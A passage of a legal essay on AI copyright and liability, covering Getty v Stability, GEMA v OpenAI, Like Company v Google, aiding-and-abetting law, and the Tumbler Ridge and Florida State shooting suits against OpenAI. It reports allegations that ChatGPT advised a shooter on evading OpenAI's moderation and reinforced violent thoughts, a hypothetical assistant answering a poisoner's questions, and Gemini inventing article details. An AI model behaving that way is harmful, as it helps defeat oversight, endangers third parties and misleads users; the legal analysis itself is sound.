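Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on 16 December 2025, according to the law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn. She refused Stability permission to appeal over the trade marks, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. Getty argues that an article can be an infringing copy even if it has never contained a copy of the work. Tobitt (2025), in the trade paper Press Gazette, quotes the judge's comment that this point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in early November 2026, judging by Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address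 all UK AI copyright questions*. It does not seem to have ruled by early December.

The appeal will not settle whether training a model in Britain on unlicensed photographs is lawful, because Getty withdrew that claim. Mondaq reports that Smith had wording added to her order to clarify that she had not decided the question.

### Nine songs in Munich

A week after the London judgment, a German court decided that OpenAI's models did contain copies. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, had sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling Of The Munich Regional Court (GEMA V OpenAI)* lists Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken" among them. GEMA said that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics and that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them in response to simple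 prompts.

OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts and only reflect statistical patterns in the training data, according to the legal directory Chambers and Partners. This defence resembled the view of Stable Diffusion that Smith had just accepted.

According to PwC's *LG München*, the Munich Regional Court compared the lyrics in the training data with those in the outputs and found them too long and complex for ChatGPT to have produced by chance. The judges did not try to find the lyrics among the models' parameters. They concluded that the models contained the lyrics in a form that people could get back out, which made them copies under copyright law.

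Nobody can read a song's lyrics in the raw data of a zip file, but the file is still a copy of them because a computer can restore the text. The comparison with a model is imperfect, since a zip file gives back the same text every time and a model may not. GEMA itself complained that ChatGPT had attributed altered lyrics to the songwriters, and Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that the court dismissed that part of the claim. But the court's inference is hard to avoid for the passages that ChatGPT reproduced nearly word for word.

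The London and Munich rulings conflict less than they appear to. GEMA chose nine famous songs whose lyrics appear on many websites, and showed ChatGPT repeating them. In London, Smith made no comparable finding that Stable Diffusion had stored any photograph. The rulings do treat a model's parameters differently, but one model may have memorised some works while another memorised none of those in dispute.

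OpenAI also relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, reports that the court applied the exception to assembling training data but not to the training itself.

### Why OpenAI and not the user

The court also held OpenAI responsible for a second set of copies, the lyrics that appeared on users' screens. According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, the court reasoned that OpenAI had selected the lyrics as training data, trained the models on them and run the models, and that it was responsible for how the models were built and what they had memorised. The court also reasoned that the users' prompts were simple and that the models determined what the answers contained.

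Perplexity would dispute nearly all of this, since it argues from *Cablevision* that its users make the copies. An American judge applying the volitional conduct test might agree with Perplexity if a user asked for the lyrics to a named song. But Cablevision's customers recorded programmes from television broadcasts, whereas ChatGPT's users got the lyrics from OpenAI's own model.

The court's reasoning depends partly on the simplicity of the prompts. Thyagarajan writes in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* that simple prompts do not transfer liability to the user. A user who works hard to get round the model's safeguards might be responsible. OpenAI described the Times's testing as roughly this kind of effort, though typing the opening of an article and asking for the rest is a fairly simple method.

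Because OpenAI had made the copies, GEMA did not have to prove that any user infringed. This helped GEMA because German law allows some copying for private use. If users had made the copies, many of them might have acted lawfully, leaving little for which OpenAI could be secondarily liable. GEMA also did not have to show what OpenAI knew about its users, and it made no difference why they wanted the lyrics.

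Under German copyright law, a claimant can get an injunction without proving fault, but damages require intent or negligence. The Munich court upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* adds that the injunction forbids OpenAI to store the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, which would be difficult to obey with a model that has memorised them.

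OpenAI's appeal is before Munich's Higher Regional Court, which does not seem to have ruled by early December 2026. GEMA won again in the lower court on 31 July 2026, when it largely upheld GEMA's claims against Suno, whose model generates music, over six songs including "Daddy Cool" and "Mambo No. 5". According to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de, Suno denied copying the songs directly but admitted using "Forever Young" during development. The Suno ruling was not final either.

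### The dolphins of Lake Balaton

Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* (2025) reports that the Munich judges saw no need to ask the EU's Court of Justice for guidance. A Hungarian court did ask for guidance in *Like Company v. Google*. The Court of Justice's answer to a question of EU law also binds other national courts that face the same question, so the case may affect OpenAI's appeal.

Like Company runs Hungarian news sites that earn money from advertising. One of them reported in July 2023 that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, recounts what happened when an unknown user asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, to summarise the article. Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water, and mentioned critics who feared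 for the dolphins. None of this was in the article. (A pool of that size would hold 1,875.)

The company relies on a right that the EU gave press publishers in 2019 over the online use of their publications, and does not claim copyright in its articles. The Hungarian court referred four questions, two about training and two about answers. One is whether a chatbot's provider is responsible for reproducing an article when a user's instruction quotes or refers to it and the chatbot's answer displays some or all of it.

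At a hearing in March 2026, a judge asked Google's lawyer whether the company accepted that a model might memorise text. He replied that memorisation could not be completely ruled out in a statistical system, but that there was no evidence of it in this case, according to Hong of Courthouse News. In an American case before *Cox* was decided, a publisher would have quoted that answer as proof of knowledge.

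The Court has not decided the case yet. Maciej Szpunar, one of the Advocates General who give the Court independent opinions before the judges rule, delivered his on 3 November 2026. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the judges not to answer the training questions, because nothing suggested that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He discussed them anyway, warning that some of his views were provisional, and concluded that the text and data mining exception generally permits training. That conclusion is better for developers than the Munich ruling, and OpenAI will presumably cite it on appeal.

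Szpunar's advice on chatbot answers is less favourable to Google. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he advises that anyone may repeat the facts in a news story. But a chatbot's answer can infringe if the chatbot got round a paywall or similar barrier to reach the article, or if the answer follows the article's wording and form so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Rijo reports that Szpunar did not think the dolphin answer met this test, which is unsurprising because Gemini seems to have invented most of it.

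He then turned to whether the provider is the one using the article. In his view, the provider is responsible if this kind of use is inherent in its business model, or if it has failed to take suitable measures to counter such use credibly and effectively.

The second condition closely follows *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), a Court of Justice ruling on websites where users upload pirated films and music. The court held that a platform can itself infringe if it knows or ought to know, in a general sense, that users are doing this and does not take the measures expected of a reasonably diligent operator. American courts had already held in *Viacom v. YouTube* that such general awareness was not enough and that the platform had to know of specific clips.

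Szpunar's test would also conflict with one of the clearest American rules. Under *Grokster*, a company whose product has substantial lawful uses is not liable merely for failing to filter. Under Szpunar's test, the lack of an effective filter could be enough to make it liable. His opinion concerns press publishers, but if courts extended it to films, MiniMax would have trouble explaining why Hailuo blocked violence and nudity but not Darth Vader.

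Szpunar's approach would also have an advantage for providers, because a company with a good filter might escape responsibility for an answer that slipped through. The Munich judges held OpenAI responsible because its models had produced the lyrics, and it is not clear that a filter that usually worked would have changed that. Szpunar's approach seems fairer to a careful developer, but courts would have to judge how good a filter has to be, and filters improve quickly.

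Reuters' *Setback for Google* (2026) treated the opinion as bad news for the company, but the opinion does not bind the judges, who are now deliberating.

### If American courts followed Munich

No American court seems to have finally decided who makes the copy when an assistant recites a text. A court that adopted the Munich court's reasoning could hold a company liable, unless the copying was fair use, without first deciding what the company knew about its users' plans. The Times would not have needed a claim about ChatGPT's users, and its lawyers could have searched the logs for copies without showing that any user did wrong. CNN could rely on answers that it had prompted itself, since Perplexity would be the one copying. The studios would not need MiniMax's advertisements to prove liability, because the one-word prompt "Minions" is very simple.

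The reasoning probably would not cover lyrics that a user pasted into ChatGPT to have the spelling corrected, and it works only where producing the output is itself the legal wrong. Copyright law forbids making the copy, so a court can hold that the company made it. If a user poisons somebody with the help of an accurate answer about chemicals, the company did not poison the victim, and the victim's family would have to argue that it helped the user do so.

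## Twitter v. Taamneh: aiding and abetting outside copyright

The poisoning victim's family would accuse the company of aiding and abetting, a claim that *Cox* seems to have ruled out for copyright owners but not for anyone else. Most of the rules come from state courts. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, collects such rules in books called Restatements, and courts usually start from section 876(b) of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1979). Under that section, someone who knows that another person is breaching a legal duty, and substantially helps or encourages the breach, is liable for the harm it causes. Under the Institute's commentary, the help must also be a substantial factor in causing the wrong, a point one judge stressed in the Vermont case *Concord General Mutual Insurance Company v. Gritman*.

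Aiding and abetting, unlike conspiracy, does not require an agreement with the wrongdoer. Because conspirators agree to a plan, courts hold each of them responsible for whatever the others foreseeably do to carry it out. People who only aid and abet do not usually face such broad liability, as ALI's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Torts 2d and Torts 3d* (2023) explains.

In *Halberstam v. Welch*, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. turned this rule into a three-part test that requires a wrong, the defendant's general awareness of having a role in it, and the defendant's knowing and substantial help. Judge Wald, who wrote the opinion, was strongly influenced by how long the help had lasted, one of six factors for judging whether it was substantial. Linda Hamilton, the burglar's bookkeeper, contributed little to any single burglary, but over five years her paperwork became essential to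 a business that had to turn stolen jewellery and antiques into money that looked legitimate. The length of her involvement also helped to prove what she knew.

The court added that encouragement without practical help can be enough, and that "suggestive words" may count if they "plant the seeds of action". According to emptywheel's *Jack Smith Takes Up the Aid and Abet Theory* (2024), Judge Amit Mehta quoted these lines in 2022 when he ruled that Donald Trump might plausibly be liable for assaults on police officers at the US Capitol. A chatbot supplies mostly words, so this passage may help a plaintiff more than the facts about bookkeeping.

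### The Reina nightclub

In 2016 Congress amended the Antiterrorism Act so that American victims of terrorism could sue people who knowingly gave substantial assistance to an attack, and it named *Halberstam* as the framework for those suits. In 2017 Abdulkadir Masharipov killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on behalf of ISIS. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, which owns YouTube. They alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms to recruit, raise money and spread propaganda, and that they had earned advertising revenue from its posts.

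The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in May 2023, in an opinion by Justice Thomas. He accepted that ISIS had committed a wrong and that the companies knew they were playing some role in its activities. The claim failed on the last element because the family had not shown that the companies knowingly gave substantial help to the Reina attack.

The family argued that the platforms had actively helped ISIS, mainly because their recommendation software showed ISIS videos to people likely to be interested in them. But the software matched any content with any user likely to view it, and Justice Thomas treated it as part of the platforms' infrastructure. The platforms gave ISIS no special treatment or encouragement. The U.S. Supreme Court described their relationship with ISIS as "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent," the same as their relationship with most users.

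The help was also only distantly connected to the attack. Nobody alleged that Masharipov or ISIS had used the platforms to plan it. If general help to ISIS had been enough, the companies would have been liable for every ISIS attack anywhere in the world.

The remaining complaint was that the companies had not removed enough ISIS accounts. Courts rarely treat inaction as aiding and abetting unless the defendant had a duty to act, and the family could not identify any duty for communication services to cut off customers who use them for illicit ends. Thomas thought creating a social media platform was no more culpable than creating email or mobile phones.

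The plaintiffs also alleged that Google had reviewed and approved ISIS videos for a programme that shares advertising revenue with the people who post them. Unlike the other allegations, this one concerned something Google did rather than something it failed to do. The Court rejected this claim too, because the complaint did not state how much money ISIS received, how many accounts Google had approved or what the videos contained. A more detailed complaint might have survived.

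### The sliding scale

Thomas explained that courts weigh knowledge and substantial help together, so weaker proof of one requires stronger proof of the other. If someone lends a robber a pen, the help is trivial, and a court would want proof that the lender knew about the robbery and wanted it to succeed. A court could infer guilt from much weaker evidence of knowledge if someone built the robber a device that opens one particular bank's vault, because that service is so unusual.

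Pillard (2026), in *Atchley v. AstraZeneca UK Limited*, adds that the more closely the defendant's help relates to the wrong, the more easily a court can infer that the defendant took part in it. If the connection is loose, the plaintiff needs stronger proof of intentional and substantial help.

Her case shows what a successful claim looks like, at least at the stage when a court assumes the allegations are true. Jaysh al-Mahdi, an Iraqi militia, had taken over Iraq's health ministry while attacking Americans. According to the victims, drug and equipment makers won contracts from the ministry by giving the militia cash bribes, typically 20% of the price, and free drugs to sell on the black market. The companies' agents signed contracts in a building with "Death to America" slogans on the walls, and some American officials called the militia "The Pill Army".

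The companies argued that the victims had to connect a particular bribe to a particular attack. Pillard disagreed, because money is interchangeable and the claims covered only attacks in Iraq while the companies were paying. Since the connection was somewhat loose, the victims needed a stronger showing on everything else, but she thought their allegations were enough. The companies allegedly knew what the militia did with the money and supplied the militia in a way they did not supply ordinary customers, whereas ISIS in *Taamneh* had opened accounts like everyone else.

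### Guns and morphine

Mexico's suit against seven American gun makers was much closer to *Taamneh*. A federal statute protects gun makers from most claims over crimes committed with their products, unless the makers knowingly broke a law on gun sales. Mexico therefore argued that the makers had aided and abetted dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers. All nine Justices voted against Mexico in *Smith & Wesson* in June 2025.

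The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) quotes Justice Kagan's opinion at length. She had little doubt that some dealers sold to traffickers and that the makers knew it. But Mexico had not identified the dealers or any specific illegal sale. The makers sold to distributors rather than directly to dealers, and Mexico gave no reason to think that the makers tracked individual dealers' conduct. They also sold to everyone on the same terms.

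Kagan contrasted this with *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), a criminal case about a mail-order pharmacy. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. Direct Sales sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. It gave him special discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, although the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it. Under Kagan's test, an ordinary merchant who knows that some customers will misuse his goods becomes an accomplice only if he also takes steps to promote the crime and make it his own.

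The Court held that the gun makers did not become accomplices by failing to do more to find the rogue dealers and cut off their supply, or by failing to make guns with serial numbers that criminals could not remove. Mexico also objected to military-style rifles and to guns with Spanish names, and Kagan answered that many law-abiding people buy them too.

An AI developer would rely on nearly all of this reasoning in its defense. It knows that some of its users are planning crimes, and it could probably do more to find them or build better safeguards, but Mexico alleged roughly the same about the gun makers and lost. Plaintiffs will reply that Mexico had to meet a standard taken from criminal law, because the statute required it to show that the makers had broken the law themselves.

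### A customer who wants to kill someone

Suppose a man with a paid account tells an assistant that he wants to kill his business partner. Over a week he asks which poison to use, how much he needs and how to avoid suspicion, and the assistant answers every time. The partner dies of the poison. No employee of the developer sees the conversation until the police ask for it, and the partner's family then sues the company.

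Some of the reasoning in *Taamneh* protects this developer. The developer offered the same assistant to everyone, and it wanted to sell subscriptions, not to help anyone commit murder. It did not give the man a discount or treat him as a valued customer, as Direct Sales did with the doctor. Before he signed up, it knew at most that its model could give such answers. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) mentions OpenAI's finding that early versions of GPT-4 would readily respond to a question about how to kill the most people with one dollar. A developer with such a finding knows that it has a problem to fix but not which customer will ask, which is about as much as the gun makers knew.

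However, the argument about distance no longer works. The plaintiffs in *Taamneh* did not allege that anyone had used the platforms to plan the attack, whereas in this case the whole conversation was planning. Stanford HAI's *Who's Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* notes that the platforms won partly because it was hard to establish that they knew their services were used in the specific attack, and asks what happens if someone uses ChatGPT directly. The family would be trying to make the developer liable only for a murder in which its own computers had supplied the method, not for every murder by a subscriber.

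The comparison with the postal service is also weaker for assistants. In passages that the law firm Rieders Travis reproduces, Thomas relied on the fact that the platforms seemed to transmit most content without inspecting it. An assistant must process a question to answer it, and its reply is new text written for that user.

The developer could answer that its software treats every question in the same way, as the recommendation software treated every video, and that the company only built the model and put it online, long before this man wrote to it. Much depends on whether a court sees the replies as the company's own acts. If it does, the developer actively helped with a particular murder. If it does not, the developer merely failed to stop a customer from misusing a general service, and *Taamneh* is a strong defence. The volition cases in copyright raise a similar question, but they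 concerned who made a copy, not who helped with a crime.

*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), which Pillard cites, shows that written instructions can be substantial help. The families of three murder victims sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which the murderer had followed closely. The federal appeals court that covers Maryland let the claim continue. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended criminals to use the book, and no AI developer is likely to concede that.

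The six factors do not all favour the same side. Poisoning depends on technical knowledge far more than stabbing does, so the nature of the crime makes the advice more important. The help amounted to a few pages of text, but it could still have been decisive. The developer would say that the same facts are in any toxicology handbook, and the family would say that the man did not find them there and might have given up if he had needed to read one. The developer was not present at the murder, but neither was Hamilton. The man was the developer's customer, and the relationship lasted a week. The family has almost no case on state of mind, because no person at the company knew about the plan.

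On the sliding scale, strong help can make up for weak knowledge, but probably not for a complete lack of knowledge. Pillard requires a plaintiff in a terrorism case to allege at least that the defendant knew its help would be used for further attacks or would make them materially more likely. The family should lose on aiding and abetting unless a court treats what the computers processed as something the company knew, even though the assistant may have given the murderer more useful help than any platform gave Masharipov.

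The family's case would be much stronger if the developer's monitoring system had flagged the conversation on the second day and an employee had read it and left the account open. The company would then have known who the man was, who his intended victim was and what method he planned to use, while its assistant kept answering him. That is close to what the drug companies allegedly did, except that the developer gave the man the same service as other subscribers. A court could reasonably send such a claim to a jury.

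If the assistant had refused every question and the employee had simply not called the police, the family would again be complaining about inaction and would need to show a duty to act. A June 2026 article by Rinkerman, published by George Mason University, lists whether chatbot providers must identify likely misuse and users with bad motives among the core issues in this area.

Monitoring therefore carries a legal risk for the developer. The platforms in *Taamneh* benefited from appearing to carry content without inspecting it, while a developer that checks prompts for signs of violence may find them and so know about them. But the same checks are good evidence that the developer did not want a user's crime to succeed, and that evidence ought to count for a lot under *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*.

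### Criminal accomplices

A prosecutor would have a harder task than the family. In American criminal law, an accomplice must usually act with the purpose of making the crime succeed. Judge Learned Hand gave the classic statement of this rule in *United States v. Peoni* (1938), a counterfeiting case, where he wrote that an accomplice has to take part in the crime as in something he wishes to bring about. He thought a seller without that wish might still be liable in a civil case if the crime was a natural consequence of the sale.

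*Taamneh* made this distinction less clear. Thomas wrote that there may be some "daylight" between the criminal and civil rules, without saying how much, but he also used the criminal formula about wishing to bring about the wrong. Defendants in civil cases now cite that formula as if it were a requirement. Pillard rejects their reading because the Antiterrorism Act requires only that the help be knowing. In her view, the platforms' lack of any wish to help ISIS defeated the claim only because the family could rely on neither a link to the attack nor unusual conduct. She also notes that courts may require a conscious intent to help from someone who merely stayed silent but accept less from someone who actively helped. Other courts could read *Taamneh* more strictly.

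Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, compares two American prosecutions to show how intent is proved against companies. Prosecutors indicted FedEx in 2014 for shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but dropped the case four days into the trial. In 2018 they indicted seven people involved with Backpage, a classified advertising site. Its staff had edited prostitution advertisements to hide what was being sold and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators. Two executives pleaded guilty, and juries convicted others. FedEx had treated the pharmacies like its other customers, while Backpage had shaped its service around illegal ones.

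The guide also considers how detailed the help was, which could count against AI developers, since few services give more detailed help than an assistant. But the people who edited Backpage's advertisements knew what the advertisements were for. A prosecutor would need similar evidence about a developer's staff, such as a decision to let a known criminal keep getting advice because the account was profitable.

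### Which state's rule

*Taamneh* interprets a federal terrorism statute, so it does not bind state courts in ordinary murder or fraud cases. The families of shooting victims who are suing OpenAI rely on state law. Many judges will follow *Taamneh* anyway, because Justice Thomas based it on common-law cases. Akerman's *Social Media Companies Not Liable for Aiding and Abetting ISIS* quotes Justice Jackson's separate opinion, in which she called the decision "narrow in important respects" and cautioned that its general principles do not necessarily carry over to other contexts.

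State courts word the test for aiding and abetting differently, and the differences could decide a case. A California appeals court, in a 2020 passage quoted by Alexi's *Can a defendant be held liable under aiding and abetting principles*, required actual knowledge that a tort "is being or will be committed", substantial assistance or encouragement, and conduct that was a substantial factor in the harm. A California judge who applied this literally would not let strong assistance make up for missing knowledge, so the poisoned man's family would lose unless somebody at the company knew. But the test also accepts encouragement in place of assistance, so a transcript in which the assistant encouraged the man could matter even if its technical advice was useless.

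Arizona courts also start from section 876(b). The Arizona law firm Robert D. Mitchell points out that the claim there does not require a pre-existing duty to the victim. That helps a family suing over something the developer did, such as supplying the answers, but probably not one suing only over its failure to report the man, because doing nothing is not assistance.

A plaintiff may prefer section 876(c), which covers someone who gives substantial help towards a harmful result and whose own conduct, considered separately, breaches a duty to the victim. The family would not have to prove that anyone at the company knew of the murder plan, but it would have to prove that the developer owed the partner a duty of care and breached it, for example by releasing a model that the developer knew would explain how to poison people.

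## The Tumbler Ridge and Florida State shootings: claims that OpenAI was an accomplice

In the poisoning example, the family's claim depended largely on whether an employee had read the conversation. OpenAI employees did review the ChatGPT conversations of a young woman who later attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and her victims accuse the company of aiding and abetting her. Florida prosecutors are investigating whether OpenAI was an accomplice to another shooting, at Florida State University, although apparently no employee had seen that user's chats.

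### Eight months before the attack

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a teacher at the secondary school before killing herself. She also injured 27 people, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

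OpenAI has admitted that it banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 because of her conversations and did not tell the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April 2026 for not telling them. Van Rootselaar got round the ban by opening a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

In their complaint, lawyers for Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom Van Rootselaar gravely injured, allege that an automated system flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning". They say that a safety team reviewed the account and urged managers to notify the police, but the managers chose to close it instead (Brumfiel, 2026, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*).

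Later complaints name the people allegedly responsible. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports allegations that OpenAI's investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, allegedly overruled them with Altman's approval. The lawyers plead this "on information and belief", meaning they expect to prove it but do not know it first-hand.

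Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the claim about Lehane "absolutely false" and said that the investigators report to him. But Kwon also referred to "our original referral decision", which confirms that the company considered a referral and decided against it. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that staff debated the question. Kwon's denial, as Bond quotes it, addresses who made the decision and why, but not whether the investigators had recommended a referral.

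### The suits in San Francisco

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco on 29 April 2026. On 2 September, thirty people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed similar complaints. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence, of aiding and abetting the shooter, and of making a defective product, ChatGPT. The government of British Columbia filed its own suit in October.

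OpenAI first asked the court to send the cases to Canada. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports the company's argument that the shooting raises questions about British Columbia's policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools. Most of the witnesses are also in British Columbia, where a Californian court cannot subpoena them. Moving the cases could affect the aiding claim more than the negligence claim, because section 876(b) of the *Restatement*, the usual starting point for aiding and abetting, is an American rule. A court in British Columbia might apply its own law on when a helper shares responsibility for a wrong.

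OpenAI has also asked the court to dismiss the claims on their merits. It filed that motion weeks before the unredacted version became public on 7 December, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report. On 3 December the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, had refused to keep the shooter's conversations entirely sealed. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) notes that she allowed only narrow redactions, and that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, covers ChatGPT. If other judges agree, plaintiffs elsewhere will find it easier to use chat logs as evidence. Corley does not seem to have ruled on either motion to dismiss.

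### Knowledge in June, help later

Van Rootselaar plainly committed the underlying wrong. The plaintiffs must also show that OpenAI gave her substantial help while knowing what it was doing. This is difficult because, by OpenAI's account, the help and the knowledge never occurred at the same time.

Until June 2025, nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about her conversations with ChatGPT. That month, reviewers learned what she had written, and OpenAI closed her account. She later used the second account, but if OpenAI is right, nobody there knew it was hers. This is nearly the reverse of the poisoning example, where an employee read the conversation and left the account open.

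The plaintiffs could close the gap with evidence that someone at OpenAI had connected the two accounts before February. Without it, they might argue wilful blindness, on the ground that a company that bans people surely expects some of them to come back and may hold names, phone numbers or payment details that would identify them. But wilful blindness under *Global-Tech* requires deliberate steps to avoid learning a fact, so merely failing to look for banned users would not be enough. The plaintiffs could also argue that OpenAI knew whatever its computers had recorded, but that argument depends on whether stored data or an automated flag counts as a company's knowledge.

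What the reviewers learned in June also matters. If she had just described violent scenes, they may have known only that she was troubled. If they found a credible threat against real people, OpenAI knew much more about her than the gun makers in *Smith & Wesson* knew about any particular dealer. Even then, the plaintiffs would have to connect help that ChatGPT gave her to an attack eight months after the review.

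OpenAI says the plaintiffs quote the conversations selectively. By its count, ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures help OpenAI against the aiding claim, because someone who wants a crime to succeed is unlikely to keep refusing requests and recommending help. But they do not show how ChatGPT responded to her other requests, and a few useful answers could matter more than the refusals.

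The same figures could hurt OpenAI's defense against a negligence claim. If many of the refusals came after June 2025, its software was repeatedly turning down a banned user without anyone noticing who she was. A jury could reasonably ask why 1,800 refusals did not prompt another review.

The two sides also disagree about changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT in autumn 2025. The plaintiffs say these made it easier for the shooter to get violent content. OpenAI says she disliked the new version, said she would use another company's model, and cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%. If so, most of whatever help ChatGPT gave her came months before the attack, and another company's assistant may have helped her too.

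Corley let the parties black out specific guidance on making weapons. The redactions suggest that the court papers contain such guidance, but they don't show who wrote it or whether it had anything to do with the shooting. Mother Jones has reported that ChatGPT advised the shooter on avoiding OpenAI's moderation. If that is true, ChatGPT helped defeat the safeguard that OpenAI now relies on, and the plaintiffs would have good evidence of substantial help, though they would still need to show that a person at OpenAI had the required knowledge.

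Under *Halberstam*, encouragement can replace practical help. Gebala's lawyers say that OpenAI built GPT-4o, the model Van Rootselaar used, to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts". This alleged design applied to all users, so it better supports a claim that the product was defective than a claim that OpenAI consciously participated in one user's crime.

### The call that OpenAI did not make

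The accusation that has drawn the most attention is that OpenAI kept quiet about Van Rootselaar. That accusation fits poorly with aiding and abetting, because an accomplice has to assist or encourage the wrongdoer, and OpenAI's silence helped her only in that the police did not hear about her from the company.

A claim based only on OpenAI's silence is harder to prove as aiding and abetting than as negligence. *Taamneh* leaves room to treat inaction as aiding if the defendant had a duty to act, but plaintiffs who can prove such a duty already have much of a negligence claim. They would then need to show that OpenAI was careless and that its carelessness contributed to the deaths. To win on aiding and abetting, they would also have to prove that OpenAI consciously took part in the attack.

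The plaintiffs still have reason to plead both aiding and negligence. An accomplice is normally responsible for all of the harm, whereas California limits what a merely careless defendant pays for pain and suffering to its own share of the fault. A jury might put most of the fault on the shooter, so the aiding claim could be worth more if the plaintiffs can base it on something OpenAI did.

The main obstacle to a negligence claim is duty. American law does not generally require anyone to protect strangers from a third person, even when a phone call would be enough. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the man and released him. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court held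 that a therapist who recognises that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

OpenAI argues that it has no such duty because it is not a psychotherapist whose patient has threatened a readily identifiable person. Its argument about the relationship is strong, since confiding in a chatbot does not make a user a patient. Its argument about the victim is less convincing. A therapist has to know whom to warn, but the plaintiffs say that OpenAI should have called the police, who needed to know only who was making the threats.

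The plaintiffs' best answer is that they are complaining about ChatGPT's design as well as OpenAI's silence. A manufacturer must take reasonable care in designing its product, even if it has no special relationship with the people the product hurts. If ChatGPT's replies made an attack more likely, OpenAI helped create the danger.

The plaintiffs will have to distinguish their case from *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a Ninth Circuit decision that binds Corley. In *Dyroff*, a man used a social website to look for heroin, met a dealer there and died from what the dealer sold him. The court held that the website owed him no duty because its features were neutral tools that had not created the risk. The plaintiffs have a stronger argument against OpenAI because ChatGPT writes its replies itself, but they will have to show what those replies contributed.

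The plaintiffs might also argue that OpenAI took on the job of assessing threats and so had to do it carefully. Courts sometimes accept this argument when the effort made things worse or when someone relied on it. But probably nobody in Tumbler Ridge relied on OpenAI's investigators or knew they existed.

OpenAI's own standard for notifying the police may matter as evidence of what was reasonable. In April 2026 it said that it does so when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" to others. It could argue that a threat eight months before an attack was not imminent. The plaintiffs could reply that this standard misses people who plan for a long time, and that the company's own experts had wanted to notify the police.

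A jury would then have to decide what a report in June 2025 would have changed. In another motion, OpenAI says that much of the evidence about causation is in British Columbia, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). OpenAI will presumably point to the police, the health services and the gun laws there.

Commentators disagree about whether courts should create a duty to report. Eric Goldman, the law professor who criticised the Twitter ruling after *Cox*, sees the suits as an attempt to regulate speech and worries that strict rules would make chatbots less useful to people who need them. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, wants laws that require reporting, because only the companies' staff see the warning signs. A statute could at least set in advance how serious a threat must be before a company has to report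 it. If juries set the threshold after each tragedy, developers would have reason to report almost anyone who writes about violence, including novelists.

### The widow's suit and section 230

On 17 April 2025 a gunman at Florida State University killed two men who worked on the campus and injured at least five others. The accused, a student, Phoenix Ikner, has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty, according to PBS. His chat logs allegedly show that he consulted ChatGPT in the hours and minutes before the shooting.

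The widow of one victim sued OpenAI in a federal court in Tallahassee on 10 May 2026. News4JAX (2026) lists negligence, defective design, failure to warn, negligent entrustment and wrongful death among her claims, but not aiding and abetting. That omission is sensible, because her complaint that ChatGPT failed to flag the conversations for human review would be hard to reconcile with a claim that employees knew about them.

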